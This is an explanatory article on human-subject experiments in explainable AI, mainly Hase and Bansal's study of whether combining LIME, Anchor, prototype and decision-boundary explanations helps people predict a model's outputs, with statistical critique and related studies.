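# Whether combining several explanations helps people predict a model's behaviour

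## Predicting a model from explanations, and the ways of combining them

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the outputs of a machine learning model. Researchers use it to test explanation methods, which produce information about why a model gives its outputs. They show people explanations, ask what the model will output for a particular input, and count the right answers. Often each person sees one kind of explanation. In a smaller group of experiments, people see several kinds, which can help show whether adding a second explanation improves prediction.

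Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one test item, a participant reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" and learns that the network classified it as positive. An explanation lists the words that mattered. "Funny" and "moment" count toward positive, "sucks" counts against it with a weight of −0.23, and the total is 1.04, which is strongly positive. The participant must then predict the network's output for an ungrammatical edited version: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." This version keeps the two positive words and replaces "sucks" with "bothers", so a participant who followed the weights would correctly guess positive again.

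A participant's score depends only on whether their predictions match the network's, not on whether the review really is favourable, how satisfied they are with the explanation or how much they trust the network. A good score also doesn't prove that the participant understands the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the output of a simulated time-series classifier from highlighted stretches of the curve. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using.

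### Two prediction tasks

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard definitions of forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and says what change to the input would produce a different one.

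Researchers now use the name "counterfactual simulation" for two different exercises. In one, people edit the input themselves, and in the other, they predict the result of an edit made for them. Hase and Bansal use the second, as in the film-review item, because it is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about a passage of text. It keeps the passage, replaces the question, and has a predictor guess the model's new answer twice. The first guess uses the original input *x*, the model's answer *y* and the edited input *x′*. The second also uses *e*, an explanation of *y*, so any gain in accuracy comes from *e*.

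Other experimenters keep the original definition and have participants do the editing. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave people the measured attributes of a wine or a mushroom and asked them to move one slider to change a small neural network's classification. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had people rewrite hotel reviews to lower the confidence of a classifier that separates genuine from fake reviews.

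Scores for predicting a model's output are not comparable with scores for making an edit that changes it. Someone guessing blindly which of two outputs follows an edit has a 50% chance of being right, but a blind edit has no such baseline. In the wine task, people who had studied linear weights flipped the network's output in 43.6% of trials, and people who had studied a decision tree did so in 26.8%. Both figures are success rates for edits, so being below 50% does not make them worse than chance.

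### The explanations that recur

Most of the explanations in these experiments are local, meaning that they concern one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs.

The word weights in the film-review item come from LIME, a local method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. Hase and Bansal showed participants five words with their weights, a baseline, and the total.

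Anchor looks for a sufficient rule, a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same. For the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network classified as positive, the rule was the single word "bittersweet". If an edit removes that word, the rule can't be used to predict whether the output will change.

A prototype explanation shows the reader a similar known case. For the review with the funny moment or two, the nearest case was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", which is also grudging but positive. The reader has to work out what the two sentences have in common. Importance scores help a little, and here they highlighted "but" and "funny".

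A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that flips the output. Despite the name, people may also receive this explanation in a forward simulation test. Hase and Bansal call their version a decision boundary explanation. Their method generates thousands of altered inputs, keeps those that get the opposite output, and picks the one with the fewest edits. For the "bittersweet" sentence, it produced "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the network classified as negative.

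A saliency map is a feature attribution (a score for each part of the input) drawn over an image or a game screen. On a photograph that a classifier labels "goldfinch", the map might be bright over the bird's head and dark over the branch. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) told participants to think of the bright areas as "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This is a little misleading, because the map shows how much the output changes when that part of the screen changes.

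A decision tree is a chain of threshold questions. One path through the tree for wine was roughly this: if alcohol is above 11, vinegar taint is below 0.56 and sulphates are above 0.5, the wine is Type 2. In a survey of human studies in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) notes that researchers usually fit such a tree as a simple approximation of a complex model, then show people the tree instead. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used the tree as a global explanation and compared it with a global set of linear weights, where the reader multiplies each attribute by a fixed factor and adds the products.

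### Four ways of combining explanations

The most direct way to combine explanations is to show them side by side. In Hase and Bansal's Composite condition, participants saw LIME, Anchor, prototype and decision boundary explanations of the same output together. Anderson and colleagues studied an agent that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each decision, participants predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw two explanations of the choice, a set of saliency maps and a set of reward bars. The reward bars split the agent's forecast of its future score into parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

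Interleaving shows one explanation at a time and varies the kind from trial to trial. In the hybrid condition of Bin Rawshan and colleagues, each trial with an explanation showed either the tree or the weights, chosen at random. Participants never had to reconcile two displays at once, but they could combine information from the two only by relying on memory.

In a chosen sequence, the next explanation depends on how the person has done so far. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, ran five rounds and scored people on how well they predicted a small image classifier that told two handwritten Japanese characters apart. There were eight explanations, one using saliency maps and one using prototypes for each of four groups of cases (correct and wrong outputs for each character). After every round, a program found the group that the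 person predicted worst and showed an explanation for that group, using whichever of the two methods the person had rated more satisfying.

The fourth way is to give several explanations of the same kind. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal regions that on their own kept at least 90% of an image classifier's confidence. Many images had more than one such region. In their goldfinch photograph, three different parts were each enough for the classifier to identify a goldfinch confidently, which a single saliency map would not show. They thought simply showing all the regions could overwhelm people, so they arranged the regions in a graph that also shows how much the confidence falls when a patch is removed.

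These arrangements demand different things of the reader, so a result for one does not carry over to the others. Showing four methods side by side requires the reader to learn four formats and compare them immediately, whereas several image regions share one format. If a side-by-side display fails because it puts too much on the screen, interleaving the same explanations might still work.

### Predicting the model is different from predicting the truth

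Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and a reader who has seen no explanation has to predict its labels. If the reader knows the true label of every review and always predicts that, they score 90% without knowing anything about the model. If the experimenter instead picks 50 reviews that the model labels correctly and 50 that it labels wrongly, the same strategy scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

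Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, and Hase and Bansal's network was right on about 81% of its test sentences, so people could often predict its output by judging the review themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct positives, wrong positives, correct negatives and wrong negatives. With this balance, someone who always gives the correct label scores 50%, as does someone who always answers "positive". In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the output unchanged, so repeating the original output also scores 50%. Yeung and colleagues likewise tested people on twelve images, three from each of the four groups.

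Another remedy is to pick a task where people cannot rely on knowing the correct answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues renamed "poisonous" and "edible" as Type 1 and Type 2. Yeung and colleagues recruited English speakers and described the Japanese characters as moon and sun symbols. Baer and colleagues used synthetic curves, and Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews because people spot them only about 60% of the time. These alternatives avoid a drawback of balancing. Half the cases in a balanced test are model errors even when the model seldom errs, so the score does not estimate how often a person would predict the model correctly in ordinary use.

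A second leak comes from the explanation itself. Hase and Bansal's materials include a review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its LIME weights sum to −0.13 on a baseline of 0.54, and the display prints the total, 0.41. A total below 0.5 means the network's output is negative, so a person can predict the output from that number alone. Explanations of this sort make the original form of forward simulation trivial, because the person sees the explanation of an output while predicting that same output. If any one explanation in a combination reveals the output, the whole combination will score near the ceiling, and the experimenter may credit the combination with a success that came from that one explanation.

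Experimenters use several methods to keep explanations from giving away the answer. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people study 16 explained examples and then predict the model's output for other inputs without explanations. Participants complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues, who also withhold explanations during the test, responded by placing one test item after every two training items. In counterfactual tests, people see an explanation for the original input and predict the model's output for an edited version. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept the explanation visible in some forward trials but hid the parts that would settle the answer, namely the highlighted path through the tree and the sum of the weighted attributes. Whether the explanation stays visible affects what a test measures. People predicted the wine classifier correctly in 74.8%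 of trials with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory.

### What a combination has to beat

An experimenter whose test is otherwise sound can still compare the combination with the wrong baseline. Suppose people predict a model correctly 60% of the time with no explanation, 62% with explanation A, 72% with explanation B, and 70% with both. The combination is ten points better than no explanation and three points better than the average single explanation (67%), but two points worse than B alone.

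Comparing a combination of explanations A and B with no explanation is the easiest test to pass and the least informative, because B could account for the whole gain while A contributes nothing or gets in the way. Anderson and colleagues split 124 participants into four groups, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The group with both scored significantly better than the group with neither, though the score graded written descriptions of how the agent worked, not predictions of its moves. The researchers pointed out that one component might account for the whole difference. They then compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and did the same for saliency maps. Pooling groups in this way shows whether each component tends to help. Testing whether both together are better than reward bars alone requires a separate comparison, which the four-group design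 allows.

A combination of explanations is worth showing only if people predict the model better with it than with the best single explanation. Otherwise, a designer could show the best one alone and give people less to read. The average single explanation is a fairer baseline when nobody knows in advance which method will suit the model, since showing every explanation then protects against a bad choice. That protection is no longer needed once a pilot study has shown which explanation works best.

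A combination of explanations may beat single ones because it adds a new kind of information. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of the work with image regions, reports that the graph of several regions raised people's average accuracy in predicting a classifier on partly hidden images from 57% to 86%, while heatmaps from two other methods did not help. The graph beat each single explanation in the experiment, but it also showed drops in the classifier's confidence, which no heatmap did. Shitole and colleagues found that people did better with the full graph than with the sufficient regions alone, so at least some of the benefit came from showing these drops and not from the number of regions.

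Sampling noise has the opposite effect and biases the comparison against the combination. The single explanation that scores best of four in a small experiment does so partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate how well it would do with new participants. A combination that scores slightly lower may therefore be as good or better. An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the single explanation before the test, or by choosing it with one group of people and running the comparison with another.

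## The experiment that combined four explanation methods

In July 2020, Hase and Bansal published the experiment that used the "funny moment" and "bittersweet" film reviews. It compared LIME, Anchor, prototype and decision boundary explanations with a Composite that showed all four together. Hase and Bansal expected the methods to supply complementary information because they "take distinct approaches to explaining model behavior". If they were right, people who saw the Composite should have predicted the model's behaviour better than people who saw only one type of explanation.

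The Composite didn't clearly improve people's predictions. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on film reviews and 0.3 points on income records, with a margin of error of more than ten points on both estimates. The experiment gives little reason to think that four explanations help more than one, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

### The models, the participants and the tests

The film data contain 10,662 review excerpts, each labelled positive or negative. The income data contain 15,682 records of individuals, each labelled by whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal trained a small neural network on each dataset. The review network processes a sentence as a sequence of words, and the income network has two hidden layers of 50 units.

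The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal wanted this background because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. Participants came in person, learned about one explanation method, and took a short screening test on the method and the procedure. The researchers removed two people who scored badly on the screening test and one who finished extremely fast, which left 29, according to their slides. Ten of them took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

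The experiment had ten conditions, one for each pairing of a dataset with LIME, Anchor, prototypes, decision boundaries or the Composite. Hase and Bansal assigned people at random until every condition had at least three full tests, then assigned everyone else to the Composite. The Composite received 574 responses, compared with around 400 for each single method.

Each test had a forward part and a counterfactual part. In the forward part, a participant studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the network's outputs, but no explanations. The participant then predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, the participant studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

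The counterfactual part had two rounds. In both, the participant saw an input, its correct label, the network's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. The explanation of the original output appeared only in the second round. A program edited reviews by replacing up to five words with words that have similar numerical representations, and edited income records by giving one to three attributes new random values.

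Hase and Bansal measure an explanation's effect as the change in accuracy from the first round of predictions to the second. Because the same person answers the same questions twice, differences in ability or question difficulty mostly cancel out. They write that any improvement is therefore due only to the explanations, which is a little too strong, because people might do better the second time from having studied the examples twice, or worse because they are tired. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so there is no way to subtract these effects. They matter less when comparing the Composite with LIME, since both groups had the same practice.

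A group that scores low by chance on its first attempt would also tend to improve on its second, whatever it saw in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the average or, in one case, just over a point below it.

### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The number in brackets is half the width of the 95% confidence interval, so +3.80 (11.09) means the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15.

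| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 (9.58) | +11.25 (8.83) | +5.70 (9.05) | +5.25 (10.59) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (9.43) | +5.01 (8.58) | +0.86 (10.48) | +5.66 (7.91) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (9.67) | +1.68 (10.07) | −2.64 (9.59) | +9.53 (8.55) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (13.25) | +5.27 (10.08) | −0.92 (11.87) | +2.48 (11.62) |
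| Composite | +3.80 (11.09) | +0.33 (10.30) | −2.07 (8.51) | +7.36 (9.38) |

The columns overlap because every response counts once under its dataset and once under its type of test. The film-review column therefore mixes forward and counterfactual questions, and the counterfactual column mixes reviews and income records. Hase and Bansal don't give separate results for combinations such as the Composite on counterfactual questions about reviews.

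None of the Composite's four changes is distinguishable from zero. The most promising is a gain of 7.36 points on counterfactual questions, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 17. A 17-point effect would be larger than anything else in the table, so this result is not good evidence that combining explanations is useless. On forward questions, the interval runs from a loss of almost 11 points to a gain of about 6.

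The Composite did poorly against the best single explanation. It came first only on film reviews, where it beat prototypes by a negligible 0.12 points. It came second on counterfactual questions, fourth on forward questions and last on income records. Its results against the average of the four single explanations were mixed. It beat their average gain on reviews (1.1 points) and counterfactual questions (5.7), but fell short of it on income records (5.8) and forward questions (0.8).

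Only two of the twenty changes in the table are statistically significant: LIME's gain on income records (p = .014) and the prototypes' gain on counterfactual questions (p = .032). If no explanation had any effect, twenty tests at the 5% level would still produce one significant result on average. A standard correction for twenty tests would lower the threshold to .0025, and neither result would meet it. These two gains are the best evidence in the experiment that any explanation helped, but they are too weak to use as a benchmark that the Composite failed to reach.

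The participants still had plenty of room to improve. After they saw explanations, their best average accuracy was about 82% on income records, with LIME, and 66% on reviews, with the Composite. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

Later work with a different kind of model suggests that some explanations can pass before-and-after tests of this kind, despite weak results like these. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) adapted the counterfactual test to language models that answer yes/no questions and explain their answers in prose. Human participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it, and they predicted better with it. Each prediction used a single explanation, so the result doesn't show whether combining explanations helps, but it does show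 that people can pick up useful information in this format.

### Did the other explanations cancel LIME's benefit?

On income records, people improved by 11.25 points with LIME alone, which was a significant change, and by 0.33 points with LIME plus three other explanations. These two results don't establish that the extra explanations destroyed LIME's benefit, though participants may have lost the useful numbers among everything else on the screen.

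But a significant result for LIME and a non-significant one for the Composite doesn't show that LIME did better. A true improvement of 6 points for both would fit comfortably inside both intervals. Comparing the two methods requires testing the difference between them, and Hase and Bansal report no such test.

The published 95% intervals allow a rough test of the 10.9-point gap between LIME and the Composite. Each interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of its estimate, so the standard error is 8.83 / 1.96 = 4.5 points for LIME and 10.30 / 1.96 = 5.3 points for the Composite. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 4.5² + 5.3², or about 6.9 points. The gap is then about 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96 (p ≈ .11), and its 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +24 points.

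The independence assumption isn't quite right, because both groups answered the same questions. If some questions become easier with any explanation at all, both estimates share that part of the error, and it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The true z would then be somewhat higher than 1.6.

But one test contained up to 64 questions, so as few as three people could have supplied LIME's 179 responses on income records. Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals by bootstrap, redrawing people and questions at random from the data many times and recalculating the change each time. With only a handful of people, this method tends to understate how much a new group's results might differ, so accurate intervals would probably be wider than the published ones. The change for LIME on income records is also the largest of the twenty, so luck has probably inflated it.

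The evidence slightly favours LIME alone for income records, so someone who had to choose one display for this network should choose LIME. Showing that people predict worse when they see more explanations would require better evidence.

The same calculation is even less decisive for counterfactual questions, where the prototypes' gain exceeded the Composite's by 2.2 points. The standard error of that gap is about 6.5 points, so z is about 0.3, which is far too small to distinguish the two.

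### How many people a clear answer would take

Suppose that people predict a model correctly 70% of the time with the best single explanation and 75% of the time with a combination. Five points would be a worthwhile gain, comparable to most of the positive changes in the table. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. If every response were independent, the number needed in each group would be

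n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much answers vary between right and wrong, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. Halving that difference would therefore roughly quadruple the number of responses needed.

Responses from one person are not independent, though. Someone who has misunderstood the explanations will get many questions wrong, and the twentieth wrong answer adds less information than the first. If each person gives 32 answers, even a fairly low correlation of 0.05 between any two of them multiplies the number of responses needed by 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55. Each group then needs about 3,200 responses, from about 100 people. The Composite had 574 responses across both datasets and both kinds of test, from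 at most 15 of the 39 tests.

Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. With the same correlation, the experimenter would need more than 60 people in each group even if each person answered an unlimited number of questions.

This calculation treats each group as taking one test, but Hase and Bansal measured changes within people, which can be more precise. Their reported intervals can be used to check the result. Detecting a five-point gap with the same reliability would require a standard error of about 1.8 points. On income records, the standard error of the gap between LIME and the Composite was about 6.9 points, nearly four times as large. Because precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, the experiment would have needed about fifteen times as much data, or roughly 2,700 responses for LIME and 3,800 for the Composite. These numbers are close to the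 3,200 from the formula.

With the data they had, the gap between LIME and the Composite would have needed to be about 19 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gap had been the 10.9 points they observed, a test would have detected it only about a third of the time. A non-significant difference was therefore the most likely outcome whether or not the extra explanations did harm.

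The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. For comparison, Baer and colleagues ran an experiment with simulated time-series classifications and reported how widely individual scores varied over 20 test questions in each of four groups. The scores varied more than chance would have produced if the answers had been independent, and the excess implies a correlation of between 0.01 and 0.22, depending on the group. The experimenter above would need about 50 people per group if the correlation were 0.01 and about 300 if it were 0.22.

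The highest correlation came from the group with fully correct explanations. Some people in that group worked out how to use the explanations and predicted almost everything correctly, while others stayed near chance. Explanations that help some readers a lot and others not at all are particularly hard to evaluate with a small sample. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people per group, which they calculated would give them an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 points. Their two best groups differed by 6.6 points, a difference they could neither confirm nor dismiss.

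### Other differences between the Composite and its parts

The experiment isn't a clean comparison of one explanation with four, because Hase and Bansal changed two of the explanations when they put them in the Composite. More participants would have narrowed the intervals but wouldn't have fixed this problem.

The decision boundary explanation normally shows a path that starts from the original input and makes one edit at a time until the output flips. Each step has a score for how strongly the network favours one output over the other. Participants who saw only this method got up to four steps. The Composite included only the last step, which shows the set of changes that flips the output. This saved space but removed the information about how much each edit contributed.

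The prototype explanation changed more fundamentally. LIME, Anchor and decision boundaries can explain any network from the outside, but the prototype method is itself a neural network that compares an input with stored known cases and gives it the class of the closest one. Hase and Bansal built it by replacing the ordinary network's final layer with a layer of prototypes and training the result further. For the Composite, they froze the layers from the ordinary network so that the prototypes would reflect how that network represents its inputs.

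If the Composite fell short, the reason could be that it used weaker versions of the individual explanations. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the shortened decision boundary explanation and the frozen prototypes separately as well as in the combination. Hase and Bansal tested only the full versions separately.

Hase and Bansal never say explicitly which network people in the Prototype condition were predicting, but most of the evidence points to the prototype network rather than the ordinary one. They list separate accuracies for the two, 80.6% and 80.9% on reviews and 81.9% and 83.5% on income records. The explanation that participants saw included the prototype network's own score for its chosen class. In the notes accompanying their code, Hase and Bansal write that they collected the test data "using trained neural and prototype models". However, when they discuss individual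 questions, they compare answers from several conditions with a single correct output. This would make sense if everyone was predicting the same network, but also if the two networks agreed on those questions, as they presumably did on most.

If people in the Prototype condition did predict a separate network, their gain of 9.53 points on counterfactual questions is not a fair benchmark for the Composite. They would have been predicting a network that classifies by finding the closest prototype, with an explanation that showed them that prototype. People in the Composite condition were predicting the ordinary network, which doesn't classify this way. The prototype they saw came from a related network, so the similarity it displayed was at best a guide to what the ordinary network would do.

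The forward test also relies on memory, and in the Composite condition, 16 examples came with 64 explanations. A poor forward score could mean that the explanations lacked useful information, that people forgot it, or that four explanations at once overloaded them. The counterfactual test keeps the explanation in view, and the Composite's estimated change was 9.4 points better there than in the forward test. The estimate for prototypes alone was also better there, by 12.2 points, so the pattern isn't specific to combinations. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input.

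They also did not equalise reading time. Everyone in the forward test got the same 16 examples and read the explanations at their own pace, so people with four explanations may have spent longer on each example than people with one. If so, even a clear advantage for the Composite might have come partly from the extra study time. A smaller concern is that the Composite received everyone who arrived after the other conditions had filled up, so its participants were not a random draw from the same pool and may have differed from earlier volunteers.

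### People liked the Composite

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge whether an explanation revealed the reasons for an output, even if the output was wrong. The Composite averaged 4.47 on film reviews and 5.10 on income records. Only LIME scored higher, with 4.78 and 5.36. These averages are imprecise too, and most participants saw only one method per dataset, so they were not directly comparing the Composite with its parts.

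The ratings were a poor guide to which explanation helped people predict on income records. The Composite was rated only 0.26 points below LIME on the seven-point scale, but its estimated gain in accuracy was almost 11 percentage points smaller. Anchor was rated 4.99, slightly below the Composite, and people's accuracy rose by 5 percentage points with Anchor.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether people predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly. In the second round of the counterfactual test, people rated an explanation and then used it to predict the network's output for the edited input. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. Hase and Bansal concluded that they had no evidence of a relationship, but added that they had not shown there was none. That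 caution is justified, because both ranges allow a gain of 5 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. At that rate, people would be right about 20 percentage points more often after explanations rated 6 than after those rated 2.

People's satisfaction with explanations also didn't match their accuracy in an experiment with clearer results. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The simulated app applied a standard formula to the person's weight, sex, drinks, drinking time and whether they had eaten. One group received counterfactual explanations, for example that three drinks instead of four would have kept John under the limit. Another received causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group read only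 that John was over the limit. Everyone made predictions for 40 cases with feedback, then for 40 more without feedback or explanations.

Over both sets of cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group, which received no explanations, 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. On a satisfaction questionnaire with a maximum score of 40, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8. Trust followed the same order. The causal group was therefore much less satisfied than the counterfactual group, but not detectably less accurate. Its average ratings were also lower than the control group's, though that difference could be due to chance.

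The counterfactual group did best on every measure, so in this case choosing by satisfaction would have picked the right explanation. But it would also have ranked causal explanations below a bare statement of the result, even though people who saw causal explanations predicted at least as well. Warren and colleagues suggest that a causal explanation may disappoint because it repeats a fact already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual one supplies a new value. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the experiment provides evidence about using ratings to choose an explanation, not about combining explanations.

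How closely people's ratings follow their accuracy may depend on how correct the explanations are. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people rated their own understanding and the quality of the explanations. When the highlighted region was exactly right, these ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). When the region was partly wrong, most correlations were near zero. In the two groups with the least correct explanations, where people predicted barely better than chance, about 40% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Real explanation methods approximate the model to an unknown degree, and readers usually can't tell when an approximation is poor.

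Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, come closest to repeating Hase and Bansal's comparison with a larger sample. They asked 200 people to predict a simple classifier that adds up positive and negative scores for the words in a restaurant review. Some participants saw a heatmap of how much each word mattered, some saw the same numbers as a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. Afterwards they rated how predictable the classifier seemed. People rated it more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the format made no detectable difference to how well they predicted it. When the researchers added random noise to the classifier, people predicted it less well but did not rate it any less predictable.

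Unlike Hase and Bansal, Schuff and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy. In a statistical model that included several ratings and allowed for curved relationships, people who found the classifier more predictable predicted it slightly better, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse. However, the simple correlation between perceived predictability and accuracy was only 0.05, so the relationship appears only after adjusting for the other measures.

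Ratings are much easier to collect than predictions, and some designs for combining explanations depend on ratings. Yeung and colleagues' program for sequencing explanations chose between saliency maps and prototypes based on which had satisfied the person more. On this evidence, it may sometimes have picked the explanation that people liked over one that would have helped them predict the model's behaviour.

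## The view that different explanations complement each other

The methods in Hase and Bansal's Composite give different kinds of information about the model. Anchor finds a condition that is sufficient for the output. A decision boundary explanation finds a change that reverses the output, which points to something necessary for it, at least when the rest of the review stays the same. Neither describes how the network treats reviews in general, which requires a global explanation such as a decision tree. A reader with only one of these explanations will meet inputs for which it isn't enough to predict the output, and another method might supply the missing information.

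A more general argument applies whatever the methods are. A reader with two explanations can always ignore the second and make the same predictions as a reader who has only the first. If both readers use their information perfectly and reading costs them nothing, the one with two explanations can't expect to do worse. In symbols, with *x* for the input, *y* for a possible output, and *e₁* and *e₂* for the explanations:

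average of max_y P(y | x, e₁, e₂) ≥ average of max_y P(y | x, e₁)

Each side is the accuracy of a reader who always picks the most probable output given what they know. If *e₂* never changes which output is most probable, the two sides are equal and the second explanation doesn't help the reader predict the model's output.

The inequality holds on average, so a true and relevant explanation can still cause a wrong prediction in a particular case. Suppose a model approves most loan applicants with high incomes but rejects most of those who also have large debts. For an applicant with a high income and large debts, a reader who knows only how the model treats income predicts approval, while a reader who also knows how it treats debt predicts rejection. If the model happens to approve this applicant, the better-informed reader is wrong, but that reader still predicts more accurately over many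 such applicants.

No human reader meets the argument's conditions, because people misread explanations, trust inaccurate ones and run out of time. The argument is still useful for working out what went wrong in an experiment. Extra information can't lower an ideal reader's accuracy, so if people predict worse with two explanations than with one, the cause must be the time and effort of reading or the way they used what they read. If they predict equally well, the cause may be one of these, or the second explanation may have contained nothing new.

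### A toy example

Suppose each input to a model specifies whether A and B are true, and the model outputs "yes" only when both are. The four possible inputs are equally likely. A reader predicting the output tosses a coin whenever their information doesn't determine it.

| What the reader knows | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | guess | guess | guess | guess | 50% |
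| A is necessary | guess | guess | no | no | 75% |
| A is necessary, learned twice | guess | guess | no | no | 75% |
| A and B together are sufficient | yes | guess | guess | guess | 62.5% |
| A is necessary, and A and B together are sufficient | yes | guess | no | no | 87.5% |
| A and B are both necessary, and nothing else matters | yes | no | no | no | 100% |

A reader who knows only that A is necessary correctly predicts the model's output on the two inputs without A and guesses on the other two, for an average score of 75%. If the reader also learns that B is necessary and that nothing else matters, the score rises to 100%. A reader who isn't told that nothing else matters can't rule out a third requirement, so they have to guess when A and B both hold, and they score 87.5% on average.

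A second explanation adds nothing if it only repeats the first in a different format. For example, a written rule about A and a heatmap that is bright over A may give the reader the same fact. By contrast, the necessary condition and the sufficient condition in the table complement each other, yielding 75% and 62.5% separately and 87.5% together.

The choice of test inputs affects whether an experiment detects this benefit. If every test input lacks A, a reader who knows that A is necessary already scores 100%, and learning about B can't help. The mix of outputs also matters. The model outputs "no" for three of the four inputs, so always answering "no" scores 75%, as much as the reader who knows about A. If half the test inputs are "yes" cases and the rest are divided equally among the other three, always answering "no" scores 50%, while the reader who knows about A scores about 67%.

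### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

In late 2018, Anderson and colleagues tested two explanations that describe opposite ends of an agent's calculation. Saliency maps concern the agent's inputs, and reward bars concern the forecasts it uses to choose an action. They published the results in 2019 and a longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a year later (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020).

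In the game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its allies do. Most such agents learn a single number for each possible action, Q(s, a), which is the total future score expected from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The agent then takes the action with the highest number. Someone who sees expected scores of 80 for attacking one fort and 50 for attacking another knows which the agent prefers, but not why.

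Reward decomposition splits the forecast into parts. The designers define several types of reward, and a separate small neural network learns to forecast each type *c*. The agent adds the parts together:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This agent had six types of reward, one for damage and one for destruction for each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Reward bars chart the six parts for each of the four possible attacks, making 24 bars. A fort with a forecast of 80 might have a tall positive bar for destroying an enemy fort and a smaller negative one for damaging a friendly fort. The bars show the numbers that the agent adds up, whereas LIME's weights approximate a network from outside.

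The saliency maps come from altering one property of an object at a time, such as changing its health by 30% or turning it from a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the forecast changes. Five maps cover health, size, tanks, cities versus forts, and friends versus enemies.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI, though 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each session to saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. After a tutorial, everyone went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's attack, then saw the actual attack along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

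### How well people described the agent

Anderson and colleagues gave each description 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent follows a consistent rule, that it maximises its score, that it prefers to attack enemies over friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations, such as that the agent cares about its future score, and deducted a few for mistakes. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed about 90% of the time, then one of them coded the rest.

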